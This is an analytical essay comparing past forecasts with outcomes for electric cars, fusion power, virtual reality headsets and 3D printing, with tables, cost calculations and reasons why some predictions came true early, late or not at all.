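Seba's predictions about the technology itself held up well. Seba claims credit in *The Seba Technology Disruption Framework* for predicting that carmakers would sell a car with a 200-mile range for $35,000 to $40,000 by 2018, and the Chevrolet Bolt met that description. The battery forecast was, if anything, too cautious. CleanTechnica's *Solar And Electric Vehicles Will Kill Industry Dinosaurs* (2013) quotes Seba as expecting batteries to reach $250 per kWh by 2020 and $100 by 2030, but packs for electric vehicles fell below $100 in 2024.

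Seba's mistake was in his price thresholds. He put the tipping point for the mass market at a battery price of $250 to $300 per kWh, and said of $100, "it is all over". If prices fell steadily after 2015, they passed the first threshold in about 2017, when electric cars had little more than 1% of the market. Car batteries fell below $100 in 2024, but three-quarters of new cars in 2025 still had no plug. Seba's claim that petrol cars could not compete by 2025 was close to true for much of the Chinese market but wrong for most other countries.

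Seba described self-driving cars as a second wave, so his forecast for them should be scored separately. ILSR's *Will All New Vehicles Be Electric By 2030?* (2017) reports his prediction that by 2030 all new mass-market vehicles would be electric and either self-driving or "semi-autonomous". On a generous reading, "semi-autonomous" could include any car that steers itself on a motorway, which makes that part of the forecast much easier to meet than it sounds.

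RethinkX's *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* (2017), which Seba wrote with James Arbib, tied the switch to electric cars to self-driving. It forecast that self-driving electric cars owned by fleets would provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving them. It predicted that people would give up their own cars because, by 2021, shared rides would cost a tenth to a quarter as much per mile as buying a new car. It also predicted that the number of passenger vehicles would fall from 247 million to 44 million.

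No company offered rides anywhere near that price in 2021. Driverless taxis now operate commercially in more than 20 cities, mainly in China and the United States, and all are electric, according to the IEA. This is progress, but they still provide far less than 95% of American travel. Other forecasters were more cautious at the time. Business Fleet noted that Moody's and IHS Automotive expected a slower spread, and BloombergNEF said in 2017 that self-driving would have a limited effect for ten years.

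RethinkX also expected world oil demand to peak at 100 million barrels a day by 2020 and fall to 70 million by 2030. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, puts demand in 2025 at 105.1 million, according to S&P Global's *OPEC hikes 2050 oil demand forecast again* (2026). Demand would have to fall by a third in five years to match RethinkX's forecast. Electric vehicles of all kinds reduced oil demand by about 1.7 million barrels a day in 2025.

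OPEC, whose members export oil, made the opposite mistake. Its 2015 outlook projected that only 6% of the world's passenger cars would run on anything other than oil by 2040, as Autoblog (2015) reported. OPEC assumed that electric cars would improve, but not enough to compete with more efficient petrol cars. Electric cars alone had reached about 5% of the fleet by 2025. By 2017, OPEC had raised its forecast to 235 million electric vehicles in 2040, or 12% of the fleet, according to CFO. OPEC's high scenario was 516 million. The IEA now projects as many as 510 million by 2035 without new policies.

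BloombergNEF also underestimated electric car sales, though by less. In 2016 it expected electric cars to make up 35% of car sales in 2040, and a year later it raised the figure to 54%, as Ausick (2017) reported in *Electric Vehicles to Total 54% of Car Sales by 2040*. If electric cars' share keeps rising by about four percentage points a year, as the IEA expects for 2026, it will pass 35% in about 2028.

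| Forecast | Did it happen? | Date | Size | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seba, 2013: batteries at $100 per kWh by 2030 | Yes | About six years too late | Right | Not predicted |
| Seba, 2014: petrol cars unable to compete by 2025, obsolete by 2030 | Partly, mainly in China | Too early for most countries | Far too high; 25% of sales in 2025 | Too abrupt |
| RethinkX, 2017: 95% of US passenger miles in shared self-driving electric cars by 2030 | Only in some cities so far | Far behind schedule | Far too high so far | Far too abrupt |
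| OPEC, 2015: 6% of cars on non-oil fuels by 2040 | Almost | More than ten years too late | Far too low | Missed the takeoff |
| BloombergNEF, 2016: 35% of sales by 2040 | On course | Probably about twelve years too late | Too low | Right that costs would change sharply in the 2020s |

BloombergNEF expected car batteries to cost well below $120 per kWh by 2030, and Seba expected $100. Despite these similar forecasts, BloombergNEF concluded that electric cars would have about a third of the market in 2040, while Seba concluded that petrol cars would be obsolete by 2030. Cheaper batteries made it likely that electric cars would spread, but how soon they did so in each country depended heavily on taxes, emission rules, access to charging and whether anyone sold a small, cheap model.

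## Why fusion progress has not yet produced a power plant

Forecasters could plot sales of solar panels and electric cars while these were still expensive and limited, but they have no sales data for fusion power. Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Researchers have been trying to build a power plant around it since the 1950s. Between 1969 and 1995 they raised their main measure of performance about 40,000-fold, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

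### Gain and the triple product

Most designs fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach around 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. In magnetic fusion, magnets hold a thin plasma away from the walls, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. In laser fusion, a short pulse compresses a small capsule so fast that some of the fuel fuses before it flies apart.

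*Gain* (Q) is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy put in. Its value depends on where researchers measure the input, and *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) defines several versions. Scientific gain counts as input only the heating delivered to the plasma, or the laser light delivered to the target, and a value of 1 is scientific breakeven. Engineering gain is the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses to run itself, so a plant with any value above zero has power to sell.

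The underlying metric for fusion compares the rate at which a plasma produces fusion energy with the rate at which it loses heat. In a hot enough plasma, fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with n² × T², where n is the fuel's density and T its temperature. The plasma loses heat in proportion to n × T / τ, where τ, the energy confinement time, measures how well it holds its heat. Dividing fusion power by heat loss gives n × T × τ, the *triple product*.

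For scientific breakeven, a tokamak needs a triple product (density times temperature times confinement time) of roughly 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre, at a temperature of about 20 keV (230 million degrees). A denser plasma can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for a low temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of MagLIF, an American experiment that passed 10²¹ but is still short of breakeven because its fuel reached only 2.6 keV (about 30 million degrees).

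Gain rises faster than the triple product. About a fifth of the energy from each deuterium-tritium reaction goes to a helium nucleus, which can stay in the plasma and heat it. In a steady plasma, this self-heating and the outside heating together replace the heat lost. Leaving out radiation,

heat loss = fusion power × (0.2 + 1/Q)

The triple product therefore has to grow only fourfold to take the gain from 1 to 10. Once the triple product reaches six times its breakeven value, the plasma needs no outside heating, which physicists call ignition. A steady rise in the triple product should produce a sudden rise in gain, much as steady improvement in chess programs produced a fairly sudden change in who won.

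### From breakeven to competitive electricity

Suppose a plant's heating equipment puts half the electricity it uses into the plasma, and its turbines turn 40% of the plant's heat into electricity. Each megawatt (MW) of heating then takes 2 MW of electricity, and the plasma gives off (Q + 1) MW of heat.

| Gain (Q) | Electricity generated (MW) | Electricity used for heating (MW) | Left over (MW) |
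|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 2 | 6.4 |

This plant breaks even at a gain of 4, not counting the electricity for its pumps and magnet cooling. Lasers waste more electricity than magnetic heating systems. If lasers turn 10% of their electricity into light, the plant needs a gain of 24 to break even. Wurzel and Hsu think practical power will probably need a gain of at least 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers.

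To produce competitive electricity, a fusion plant must also run most of the time, have a chamber that survives intense heat and radiation, and make tritium, which is rare. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that researchers have bred tritium only under laboratory conditions. It also cites UCLA engineer Mohamed Abdou, who has said a failure in the plasma chamber could force a shutdown and months of repairs. Even a plant that met all these requirements could be too expensive to build.

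### A fast climb and a long pause

The Soviet tokamak T-3 had a triple product of about 2 × 10¹⁶ in 1969. In Wurzel and Hsu's data, the American machine Alcator A had raised the record to 1,200 times T-3's value by 1978, and its successor had raised it to 6,000 times by 1984. The Joint European Torus (JET), in England, reached about 30,000 times in 1991. TFTR, at Princeton, reached 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995, about 40,000 times T-3's value and still the tokamak record thirty years later.

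Over the full period, the record doubled every 1.7 years, about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, but growth slowed, and after 1978 it doubled only every 3.4 years. Someone who extended the full trend in 1995 would have expected a tokamak to reach the value planned for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, by about 2001, or by 2006 using the slower rate. ITER is currently scheduled to reach that value in 2039.

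The pause partly reflects researchers' goals. JET set the tokamak record for gain in 1997, at 0.67, but did not beat TFTR's triple product, which was due in large part to an exceptionally high temperature. JET's last two deuterium-tritium campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, were meant to produce long pulses and rehearse for ITER. They released 59 and 69 megajoules (MJ), each a record at the time for energy from a single fusion experiment, at gains of 0.33 and 0.37. The larger figure is about 19 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, a third of what a 60 kWh car battery stores.

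The main reason for the pause, though, is that with the magnets available at the time, a much higher gain required a much larger tokamak. ITER is nearly ten times the size of any existing tokamak, according to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024). It should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, for 400 seconds at a time, but it will not generate electricity.

ITER's planners have repeatedly postponed its first use of deuterium and tritium, from 2027 in their 2010 schedule to 2035 in the 2016 schedule and 2039 in the 2024 schedule. The date slipped by twelve years over a fourteen-year period. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* emphasises the machine's first operation, which the 2024 schedule delayed by nine years, from 2025 to 2034, compared with four years for deuterium and tritium. That comparison is a little harsh,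 because the operation planned for 2025 was a brief low-energy test of an incomplete machine.

Assembly has gone better since then. Workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the plasma chamber in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in November and expect to fit the last two by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026).

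### A sudden jump at the National Ignition Facility

Laser fusion progressed slowly for a long time and then jumped suddenly. In the 1960s John Nuckolls, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, used a pencil and a one-dimensional computer model to predict that laser fusion would need about 1,000 joules of laser energy. The eventual breakthrough took two million joules, according to the laboratory's present director, Kim Budil, who told this story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

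Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) began experiments in 2009 and planned to reach ignition by 2012, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*. It missed that date by years. In August 2021 one shot released about 1.3 MJ, roughly eight times the record set that February and 25 times the best result of a year earlier. On 5 December 2022 NIF released 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a gain of 1.5 and the first scientific breakeven in any controlled fusion experiment.

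The yield kept rising, to 5.2 MJ in February 2024 and 8.6 MJ in April 2025, when the gain was 4.13. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) says the April shot retested a target design that had earlier yielded 5 MJ, and credits the increase to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. Once the fuel heats itself, small improvements like these can have a large effect on yield.

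None of this brought NIF close to producing electricity. Its lasers used about 422 MJ of electricity for the 2022 shot. Turbines could have made about 3.4 MJ of electricity from the heat of the 2025 record shot, less than 1% of what the lasers used in 2022. With lasers as inefficient as NIF's, a whole plant would need a gain of about 500 to break even. The comparison is slightly unfair, since NIF exists mainly for nuclear weapons research and newer lasers are far more efficient. But a laser power plant would also have to fire several times a second, every day for years, and NIF fires about once a day.

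The laboratory has temporarily lowered NIF's maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ while it refurbishes worn equipment. A planned upgrade to 2.6 MJ could raise the yield above 30 MJ, for a gain of about 12.

### Whether money was the missing ingredient

Fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, was a poor reference class for fusion because fusion reactors need a plasma at 100 million degrees and a fission chain reaction doesn't. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. This seemed reasonable because physicists had discovered fission in 1938, built a reactor in 1942 and were sending electricity to a grid by 1954. The hydrogen bomb had also already released fusion energy.

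A 1976 US government plan forecast when a demonstration fusion power plant would run under different budgets. The planners expected one by 1990 if researchers got as much money as they could usefully spend, and by 1993, 1998 or 2005 under three smaller budgets. If spending stayed near its 1978 level, they expected no demonstration plant at all. Spending on magnetic fusion then fell in real terms, and by the late 1980s it was below the lowest budget in the plan. Many defenders of fusion cite the plan to argue that fusion is late because it was underfunded.

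The argument has merit because the plan's dates were conditional, so 1990 was not simply a wrong forecast. The history of the triple product also fits the argument, since governments approved TFTR and JET in the 1970s, when budgets were growing, and the record stalled when no larger machine followed.

But projects that got their money were also late. The United States paid for NIF, which reached ignition ten years after its target. Nuckolls's estimate of the laser energy required was 2,000 times too low because the physics was harder than it looked. ITER's management blames its latest delay partly on the pandemic, but also on parts that were harder to make than expected, poor quality control and overoptimistic planning. The EU's auditors estimate that Europe's share of the cost alone has risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential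 €2 trillion global*).

More money in 1976 would probably have produced a larger tokamak much sooner. There is less reason to think it would have produced a power plant by 1990, because the planners had to guess how long it would take to solve problems that nobody had yet studied at full scale. Even if underfunding fully explains the delay, it excuses the researchers more than the forecasters, because anyone predicting a date for fusion also has to predict its funding. Governments had little reason to keep paying once oil became cheap again.

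### Company targets

Private companies have generally promised fusion sooner than governments have. In 2014 the defence company Lockheed Martin said it could have a prototype of a truck-sized fusion reactor in five years and a working product in ten. It produced neither. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff, was aiming for net fusion energy by 2025 from a tokamak called SPARC, which is still unfinished.

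Helion has the earliest date for selling electricity, having agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft from a plant called Orion by 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company has since removed its prediction that Orion will produce electricity by then. The company now says on its website that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", but does not define that phrase. A Helion executive said in the summer of 2026 that the plant would not reach its full 50 MW in 2028, and full power will not come before 2029 or 2030.

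Helion originally said that Polaris, the prototype before Orion, could show net electricity as soon as 2024. The goal is now only to show "electricity from fusion", which Polaris could do even if it used far more electricity than it made. Two physicists have questioned the design in published papers. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses, and Karl Lackner doubted that the fuel nuclei could stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than its critics assume, and before the fuel cools. It publishes less of its research than its competitors do, so outsiders can't easily check its claims. Even so, investors added $35 million in September 2026, which brought Helion's latest funding round to $500 million, according to Stiffler (2026), in *Helion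 funding round grows to $500M*.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Date | Size | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion energy within 20 years | Only in experiments | 47 years late, if NIF's 2022 result counts | No figure | Not predicted |
| US plan, 1976: demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, given bigger budgets | No | Cannot be scored; the budgets never came | Cannot be scored | Not predicted |
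| NIF: ignition by 2012 | Yes | Ten years late | Gain of 1.5, later 4.13 | Missed the jump in 2021 |
| Lockheed Martin, 2014: prototype in five years, product in ten | No | Missed both dates | Nothing to measure | Far too abrupt |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2021: net fusion energy by 2025 | Not yet | At least a year late | Nothing to measure yet | Not predicted |
| Helion, 2021: net electricity as soon as 2024 | Not by September 2026 | About two years late so far | Goal since weakened | Not predicted |
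| Helion, 2023: electricity for Microsoft by 2028 | Not yet due | In doubt | Full 50 MW in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest | Not predicted |

Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could make more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. But he expects such plants to need about ten years of testing, with a commercial reactor following around mid-century. The European Commission published a fusion strategy on 2 December 2026 that aims to have rules and finance for commercial plants in place by 2034 but sets no date for producing electricity.

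### A technology with no early market

Early solar panels had small markets, but a fusion machine with a gain of 3 has no electricity to sell. A gain of 30 would not help much if the machine ran for only twenty seconds. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within ten years, but perhaps only in twenty-second bursts, and told the Financial Times that nobody could sell power from such a source.

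A fusion plant earns nothing from electricity until it meets the thresholds for gain, continuous running, chamber materials, tritium and cost all at once. If each threshold had an independent 70% chance of being met by some date, the chance of meeting all five by then would be only 17%. Some companies sell magnets or use fusion neutrons to make medical isotopes, but these businesses can succeed even if no reactor ever produces net electricity.

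The lack of an early market also makes fusion hard to forecast. Someone who expects commercial plants in 2040 and someone who expects none this century would both expect no fusion electricity to be on sale in 2026, so its absence gives no reason to prefer either view. Solar forecasters could check every year whether prices had fallen and sales had risen, but the useful evidence on fusion comes from experiments that test one threshold at a time and from whether developers meet their own dates.

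The cost threshold has also become harder to reach. In 1976 a fusion plant would have competed with coal and fission. It would now also have to compete with cheap solar panels and batteries, although a plant that ran at night and through the winter could charge more for its power than a solar farm. Fusion has no experience curve yet, because nobody has built a commercial plant. If the plants are large and take years to build, their costs may fall as slowly as those of fission reactors.

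### What SPARC could change

Optimists reply that the old record is a poor guide to the new machines because stronger magnets have removed the need for a giant tokamak. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC uses high-temperature superconductors, which carry large currents without resistance even in very strong fields, and can reach 12.2 tesla in the plasma, compared with 5.3 tesla in ITER's design. That difference alone would give SPARC about 28 times as much power per cubic metre. Wurzel and Hsu's projections for SPARC imply a triple product of up to 6.2 × 10²¹, nearly eight times TFTR's record, in a machine far smaller than ITER.

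*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reports that outside experts who reviewed SPARC's early design doubted the magnets more than the plasma physics, and that CFS has since tested 13 of the main magnets with nearly identical results. The design allows for a gain above 10, so SPARC could fall well short of that and still produce net energy, which requires a gain above 1. Shankland works for CFS, but the magnet tests are still evidence because they settle a question on which the whole design depended.

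Private investment has also weakened the old complaint that fusion lacks funding. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by TechSpot. Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone raised $1 billion in July (Proctor, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). In August the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said its SPARC demonstration reactor was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company expected to start operating SPARC within months, but Trabish also found experts still divided over when fusion could become commercial.

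A gain above 1 in SPARC would be the first scientific breakeven in a magnetic machine and would end a pause of more than thirty years. A gain near 10 would be much stronger evidence for the optimists, because it would show that a compact tokamak can sustain a plasma that mostly heats itself. If SPARC ran at full field for two or three years without reaching a gain above 1, that would seriously weaken the optimists' case, because the design has so much margin.

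Even a gain of 10 would leave most of the other thresholds untested. SPARC's pulses will last about ten seconds, and it will not breed tritium or generate electricity. The company plans to do both with ARC, a power plant it hopes to run in Virginia in the early 2030s. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's plasma physics that June, but papers cannot show how long the chamber walls will last. To test the remaining thresholds, ARC or a rival would have to run for months at a time, make its own tritium and send more electricity to the grid than it takes.

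## Why virtual reality and 3D printing fell short of forecasts

Virtual reality headsets and 3D printers have been on sale for decades, so forecasters could study buyers as well as the machines. In the early and mid-2010s, many forecasters concluded that both technologies were about to take off. The machines improved and both industries grew, but neither came near the size predicted in the best-known forecasts.

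### The virtual reality forecasts

A virtual reality (VR) headset fills the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene that shifts as the head moves. Augmented reality (AR) adds images to a view of the real world. Analysts often count the two together as "extended reality", or XR.

Facebook agreed to buy the headset maker Oculus for $2 billion in 2014. A year later, the advisory firm Digi-Capital forecast that VR and AR would bring in $150 billion by 2020. Its managing director likened the market to smartphones before the iPhone, the usual slow-then-sudden argument (Merel, 2015, *Augmented and virtual reality to hit $150 billion, disrupting mobile by 2020*). VR made up only $30 billion of the forecast (Gaudiosi, 2015, *How augmented reality and virtual reality will generate $150 billion in revenue*). Digi-Capital expected VR to have limited appeal beyond gamers because it was a closed,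 immersive experience (GamesIndustry.biz, *AR/VR to hit $150 billion by 2020*). In January 2016, the firm cut the total to $120 billion because consumer AR was running a year late, but it left the VR figure unchanged (Advanced Television, 2016, *VR revenue could be $120bn by 2020*).

The research firm IDC was even more optimistic. In 2016 it forecast that AR and VR revenue would rise from $5.2 billion that year to more than $162 billion in 2020, according to BizReport's *AR/VR $162 billion growth forecast by 2020*.

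Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016) forecast an $80 billion market in 2025, about the size of the desktop PC market in 2016. According to ITBusiness.ca's *VR & AR hold $16.1B potential for the enterprise*, the bank expected $45 billion to come from hardware and $35 billion from software. Its most optimistic case was $182 billion, more than television revenue, as NextTV's *Virtual Reality's $182 Billion Future* reported. Cynopsis noted that Goldman expected VR and AR to grow much more slowly than smartphones and tablets had at first.

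In October 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company wanted to get a billion people into virtual reality. He gave no date.

IDC later estimated worldwide spending on VR and AR in 2020 at about $12 billion, 7% of its forecast. TelecomLead's *Global XR Device Market Forecast* gives IDC's estimate of 14.5 million XR devices for 2025, many of them smart glasses that cost a few hundred dollars. Those devices would have had to sell for about $3,100 each to bring in the $45 billion that Goldman expected from hardware.

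### A peak in 2021

The table compares worldwide headset shipments with the financial results of Reality Labs, the division of Meta (formerly Facebook) that makes the Quest headsets. Shipments up to 2024 are IDC's counts, rounded. The financial figures come from Meta's annual results: Meta (2022) for 2020 and 2021, its 2024 release for 2022 and 2023, and Meta (2026) for the last two years.

| Year | Headsets shipped (millions) | Reality Labs revenue ($bn) | Reality Labs operating loss ($bn) |
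|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 11.2 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | about 7 | 1.9 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | about 7 | 2.1 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 5 to 7 | 2.2 | 19.2 |

The range for 2025 reflects different ways of counting. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR AR & VR Headsets Model Shipments Tracker* found that VR shipments fell by 28% that year. Applying that decline to IDC's figure would give about 5 million. Figures from the research firm Omdia imply 7 million, but they include glasses that plug into a phone and show a virtual screen.

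In 2021 virtual reality looked like it was taking off. Reality Labs' revenue had roughly doubled two years in a row, as UploadVR pointed out, helped by strong sales of the $299 Quest 2 while the pandemic kept people at home. If revenue had kept doubling, it would have reached $36 billion in 2025, but it stayed flat.

Meta's Reality Labs lost $83.6 billion from 2020 to 2025 on revenue of $11.8 billion. These losses overstate what Meta spent on VR because they include spending on smart glasses and long-range research. Even so, defenders of VR cannot easily blame a lack of money, as many defenders of fusion do.

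Forecasters kept expecting a recovery. IDC (2025) predicted in June that shipments would fall 12% that year because of delayed products, then grow 87% in 2026 and pass the 2021 peak. Headset shipments fell much further in 2025. Shipments of Meta's Quest models dropped 42.3%, partly because of supply problems, according to ICTbusiness' *XR Market Grew 44.4 Percent in 2025*.

The rebound has not come in 2026 either. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) reports that VR shipments fell 17% year over year in the first quarter and 18% in the second. In June, Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026) reported that Omdia expected XR shipments to fall 12% for the year, to 6.2 million devices. But Omdia counted only 1.9 million in the first half, down 38.7% from a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*.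 To meet the forecast, companies would have to ship about 9% more devices in the second half than a year earlier.

Revenue at Meta's Reality Labs fell 6% to $443 million in the third quarter, which Meta blamed on lower Quest sales. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg told investors Meta would now put AI first and release VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs". Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

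Apple released the Vision Pro in February 2024 at $3,499, and IDC estimated that it shipped about 390,000 that year. Apple updated the headset in October 2025, but buyers showed little interest, and Bloomberg reported that the company then broke up the Vision Pro team (MacRumors, *Apple Reportedly Lays Off 60 Vision Products Group Employees*, 2026). Later reports put the job cuts in Apple's headset group at around 100, with more elsewhere in the company (MacRumors, *Apple's Vision Pro Layoffs Were Broader Than First Reported*, 2026). A cheaper version looks unlikely soon, since Samsung Display has reportedly stopped developing a component for it (Mendes, *Component development for cheaper Apple Vision Pro reportedly scrapped*, 2026). By September 2026, the next Vision Pro was reportedly on "life support" while executives argued over designs (Chawake, *Apple’s next Vision Pro reportedly on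 ‘life support’ amid design debate*, 2026).

### Better headsets, little regular use

The first consumer Oculus headset, the 2016 Rift, had to be plugged into a powerful PC that cost about $1,000. Later headsets had the computer built in.

| Headset | Launch | Launch price | Pixels per eye (millions) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift | 2016 | $599, plus a PC | 1.3 | 470 g |
| Quest 2 | 2020 | $299 | 3.5 | 503 g |
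| Quest 3 | 2023 | $499 | 4.6 | 515 g |
| Apple Vision Pro | 2024 | $3,499 | 11.5 | 600 to 650 g |

The price of getting started with virtual reality fell by more than 80% in four years, and resolution nearly tripled. The headsets that most people bought did not get lighter, although the Quest 3 has a built-in computer and battery, while the Rift relied on a separate PC. Much lighter headsets have existed for several years, but they are expensive and need a PC.

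Many people who bought VR headsets soon stopped using them. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal Meta documents, that more than half of Quest headsets were no longer being used six months after purchase. A 2023 survey of American teenagers by the investment bank Piper Sandler found that 29% owned a VR device, but only 4% of those owners used it every day and another 14% every week. This suggests that access was no longer the main obstacle for them. On Steam, the largest shop for PC games, the share of users with a headset connected has stayed at roughly 1% to 2% for years. That figure is weaker evidence than the other two because it excludes people who use a Quest without a PC.

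### Why owners stopped wearing them

Discomfort is the most obvious reason virtual reality fell short of forecasts. A headset is heavy on the face, and its lenses keep the eyes focused at one distance while the eyes turn to aim at objects that appear nearer or farther away. Many people also feel sick when the scene moves and their body does not. *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* (Saredakis et al., 2020) reviewed dozens of experiments and found that an average of about 16% of participants dropped out.

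Office work is a harder test than a short game. *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener et al., 2022) compared 18 people doing their normal jobs for a week in a Quest 2 headset and a week at an ordinary desk. Two gave up on the first day in VR. The remaining 16 reported about 48% more eye strain and 42% more frustration in VR than at the desk, and felt less productive. Some got used to it over the week, and a lighter, sharper headset might have done better. But the study helps explain why headsets did not become the new PC, which Goldman's comparison with the desktop market implied they might.

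People also had few tasks that required a headset. Goldman expected games to supply only about a third of revenue and listed eight other categories, but demand has remained concentrated among gamers and companies that use VR for design and training. According to Counterpoint Research, business demand has held up better than consumer demand because firms care less about price when a headset solves a particular problem.

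For most other purposes, people already had phones and televisions, which were also improving. People could look at a phone for ten seconds or watch television with someone else in the room, advantages that don't appear in a list of specifications. Merel's comparison with the smartphone leaves these out. The smartphone replaced a phone that people already carried all day, whereas people had to form a new habit to use a headset.

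Sales of smart glasses partly support the comfort explanation. *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026) reports that they rose 167% in the first quarter of 2026, and TelecomLead's *XR Market Growth Surges 44.4% in 2025* attributes the shift to a preference for comfortable devices that people can wear all day. But most of these glasses are for taking photographs, playing audio and talking to an AI assistant, and many have no display. Because they differ from VR headsets in function as well as weight, their sales do not show that a lighter VR headset would sell.

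Meta plans to release VR glasses in spring 2027 that will allow a better test of whether discomfort has limited VR use. They weigh about 100 grams, a fifth as much as a Quest 3, with the computer in a separate unit connected by cable. In *Meta VR Glasses Hands-On*, Pero (2026) enjoyed trying them. Because they will cost $1,299.99, low sales would not prove that weight was unimportant. But if buyers have stopped using them after six months, discomfort was probably not the main problem.

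### The 3D printing forecasts

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a computer file. Charles Hull, an American engineer, invented the first commercially successful method in the 1980s, and for two decades companies used it mainly to make prototypes. Key patents then expired, small companies began selling printers for around $1,000, and journalists and consultants started writing about a revolution.

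In April 2012 The Economist put "The third industrial revolution" on its cover. The magazine expected digital manufacturing, with 3D printing as one of its main tools, to make small batches economical and bring some production back to rich countries, but it did not say when or on what scale. A year earlier it had said that nobody could predict 3D printing's long-term effect, just as nobody in 1750 could have predicted the steam engine's.

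The McKinsey Global Institute's *Disruptive technologies* (2013) estimated that 3D printing could have an economic impact of $230 billion to $550 billion a year by 2025. It attributed $100 billion to $300 billion of this to consumers, who would print products such as toys at home or buy customised ones. Printer makers and their supporters talked of a printer in every home.

Wohlers Associates, a consultancy that has surveyed the industry since the 1990s, measures the sales of printers, materials and printing services.

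| Year | Industry revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.7 |
| 2013 | 3.1 |
| 2015 | 5.2 |
| 2017 | 7.3 |
| 2019 | 11.9 |
| 2021 | 15.2 |
| 2023 | 20.0 |

3D printing revenue grew by an average of 21% a year between 2013 and 2023, so the technology has not failed as a business. But $20 billion in revenue is only about 0.1% of the value that the world's manufacturers add each year. Revenue can't be compared directly with McKinsey's range, which includes users' savings and the extra value they get from customised products. For McKinsey's lowest figure to be right, though, those benefits would have to be more than ten times what users spend.

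The home market for 3D printers collapsed soon after the boom. Stratasys, a maker of industrial printers, bought the home-printer company MakerBot in 2013 for about $400 million in shares, and was laying off MakerBot staff by 2015. In December 2015, 3D Systems, a rival of Stratasys, stopped making its $999 home printer. Most households rarely needed a small plastic object badly enough to design it, wait hours for it to print and clean it up.

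### When moulding wins

Factories make most plastic parts by injection moulding, in which a machine forces melted plastic into a metal mould. The mould is expensive, but each part after that costs very little. Printing needs no mould, but every part takes time and costly material. If M is the price of the mould, p the cost of a printed part and c the cost of a moulded one, the two methods cost the same when the number of parts is

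n = M / (p − c)

If the mould costs $10,000, a printed part $5 and a moulded part $0.50, printing and moulding cost the same at about 2,200 parts (10,000 / 4.50). For 100 parts, printing costs $500 and moulding $10,050. For 10,000 parts, printing costs $50,000 and moulding $15,000. A factory making a million toys would spend $5 million to print them or $510,000 to mould them.

As printing gets cheaper, the break-even point rises slowly at first and then very fast. The table shows what happens if the cost of a printed part falls by 10% a year and nothing else changes.

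| Cost of a printed part | Years from now | Break-even number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 0 | 2,200 |
| $2.00 | 9 | 6,700 |
| $1.00 | 15 | 20,000 |
| $0.60 | 20 | 100,000 |

The break-even point rises more in the last five years than in the first fifteen. In theory, then, 3D printing could take off suddenly after a slow start, and little change in the first decade would not be a good reason to dismiss it.

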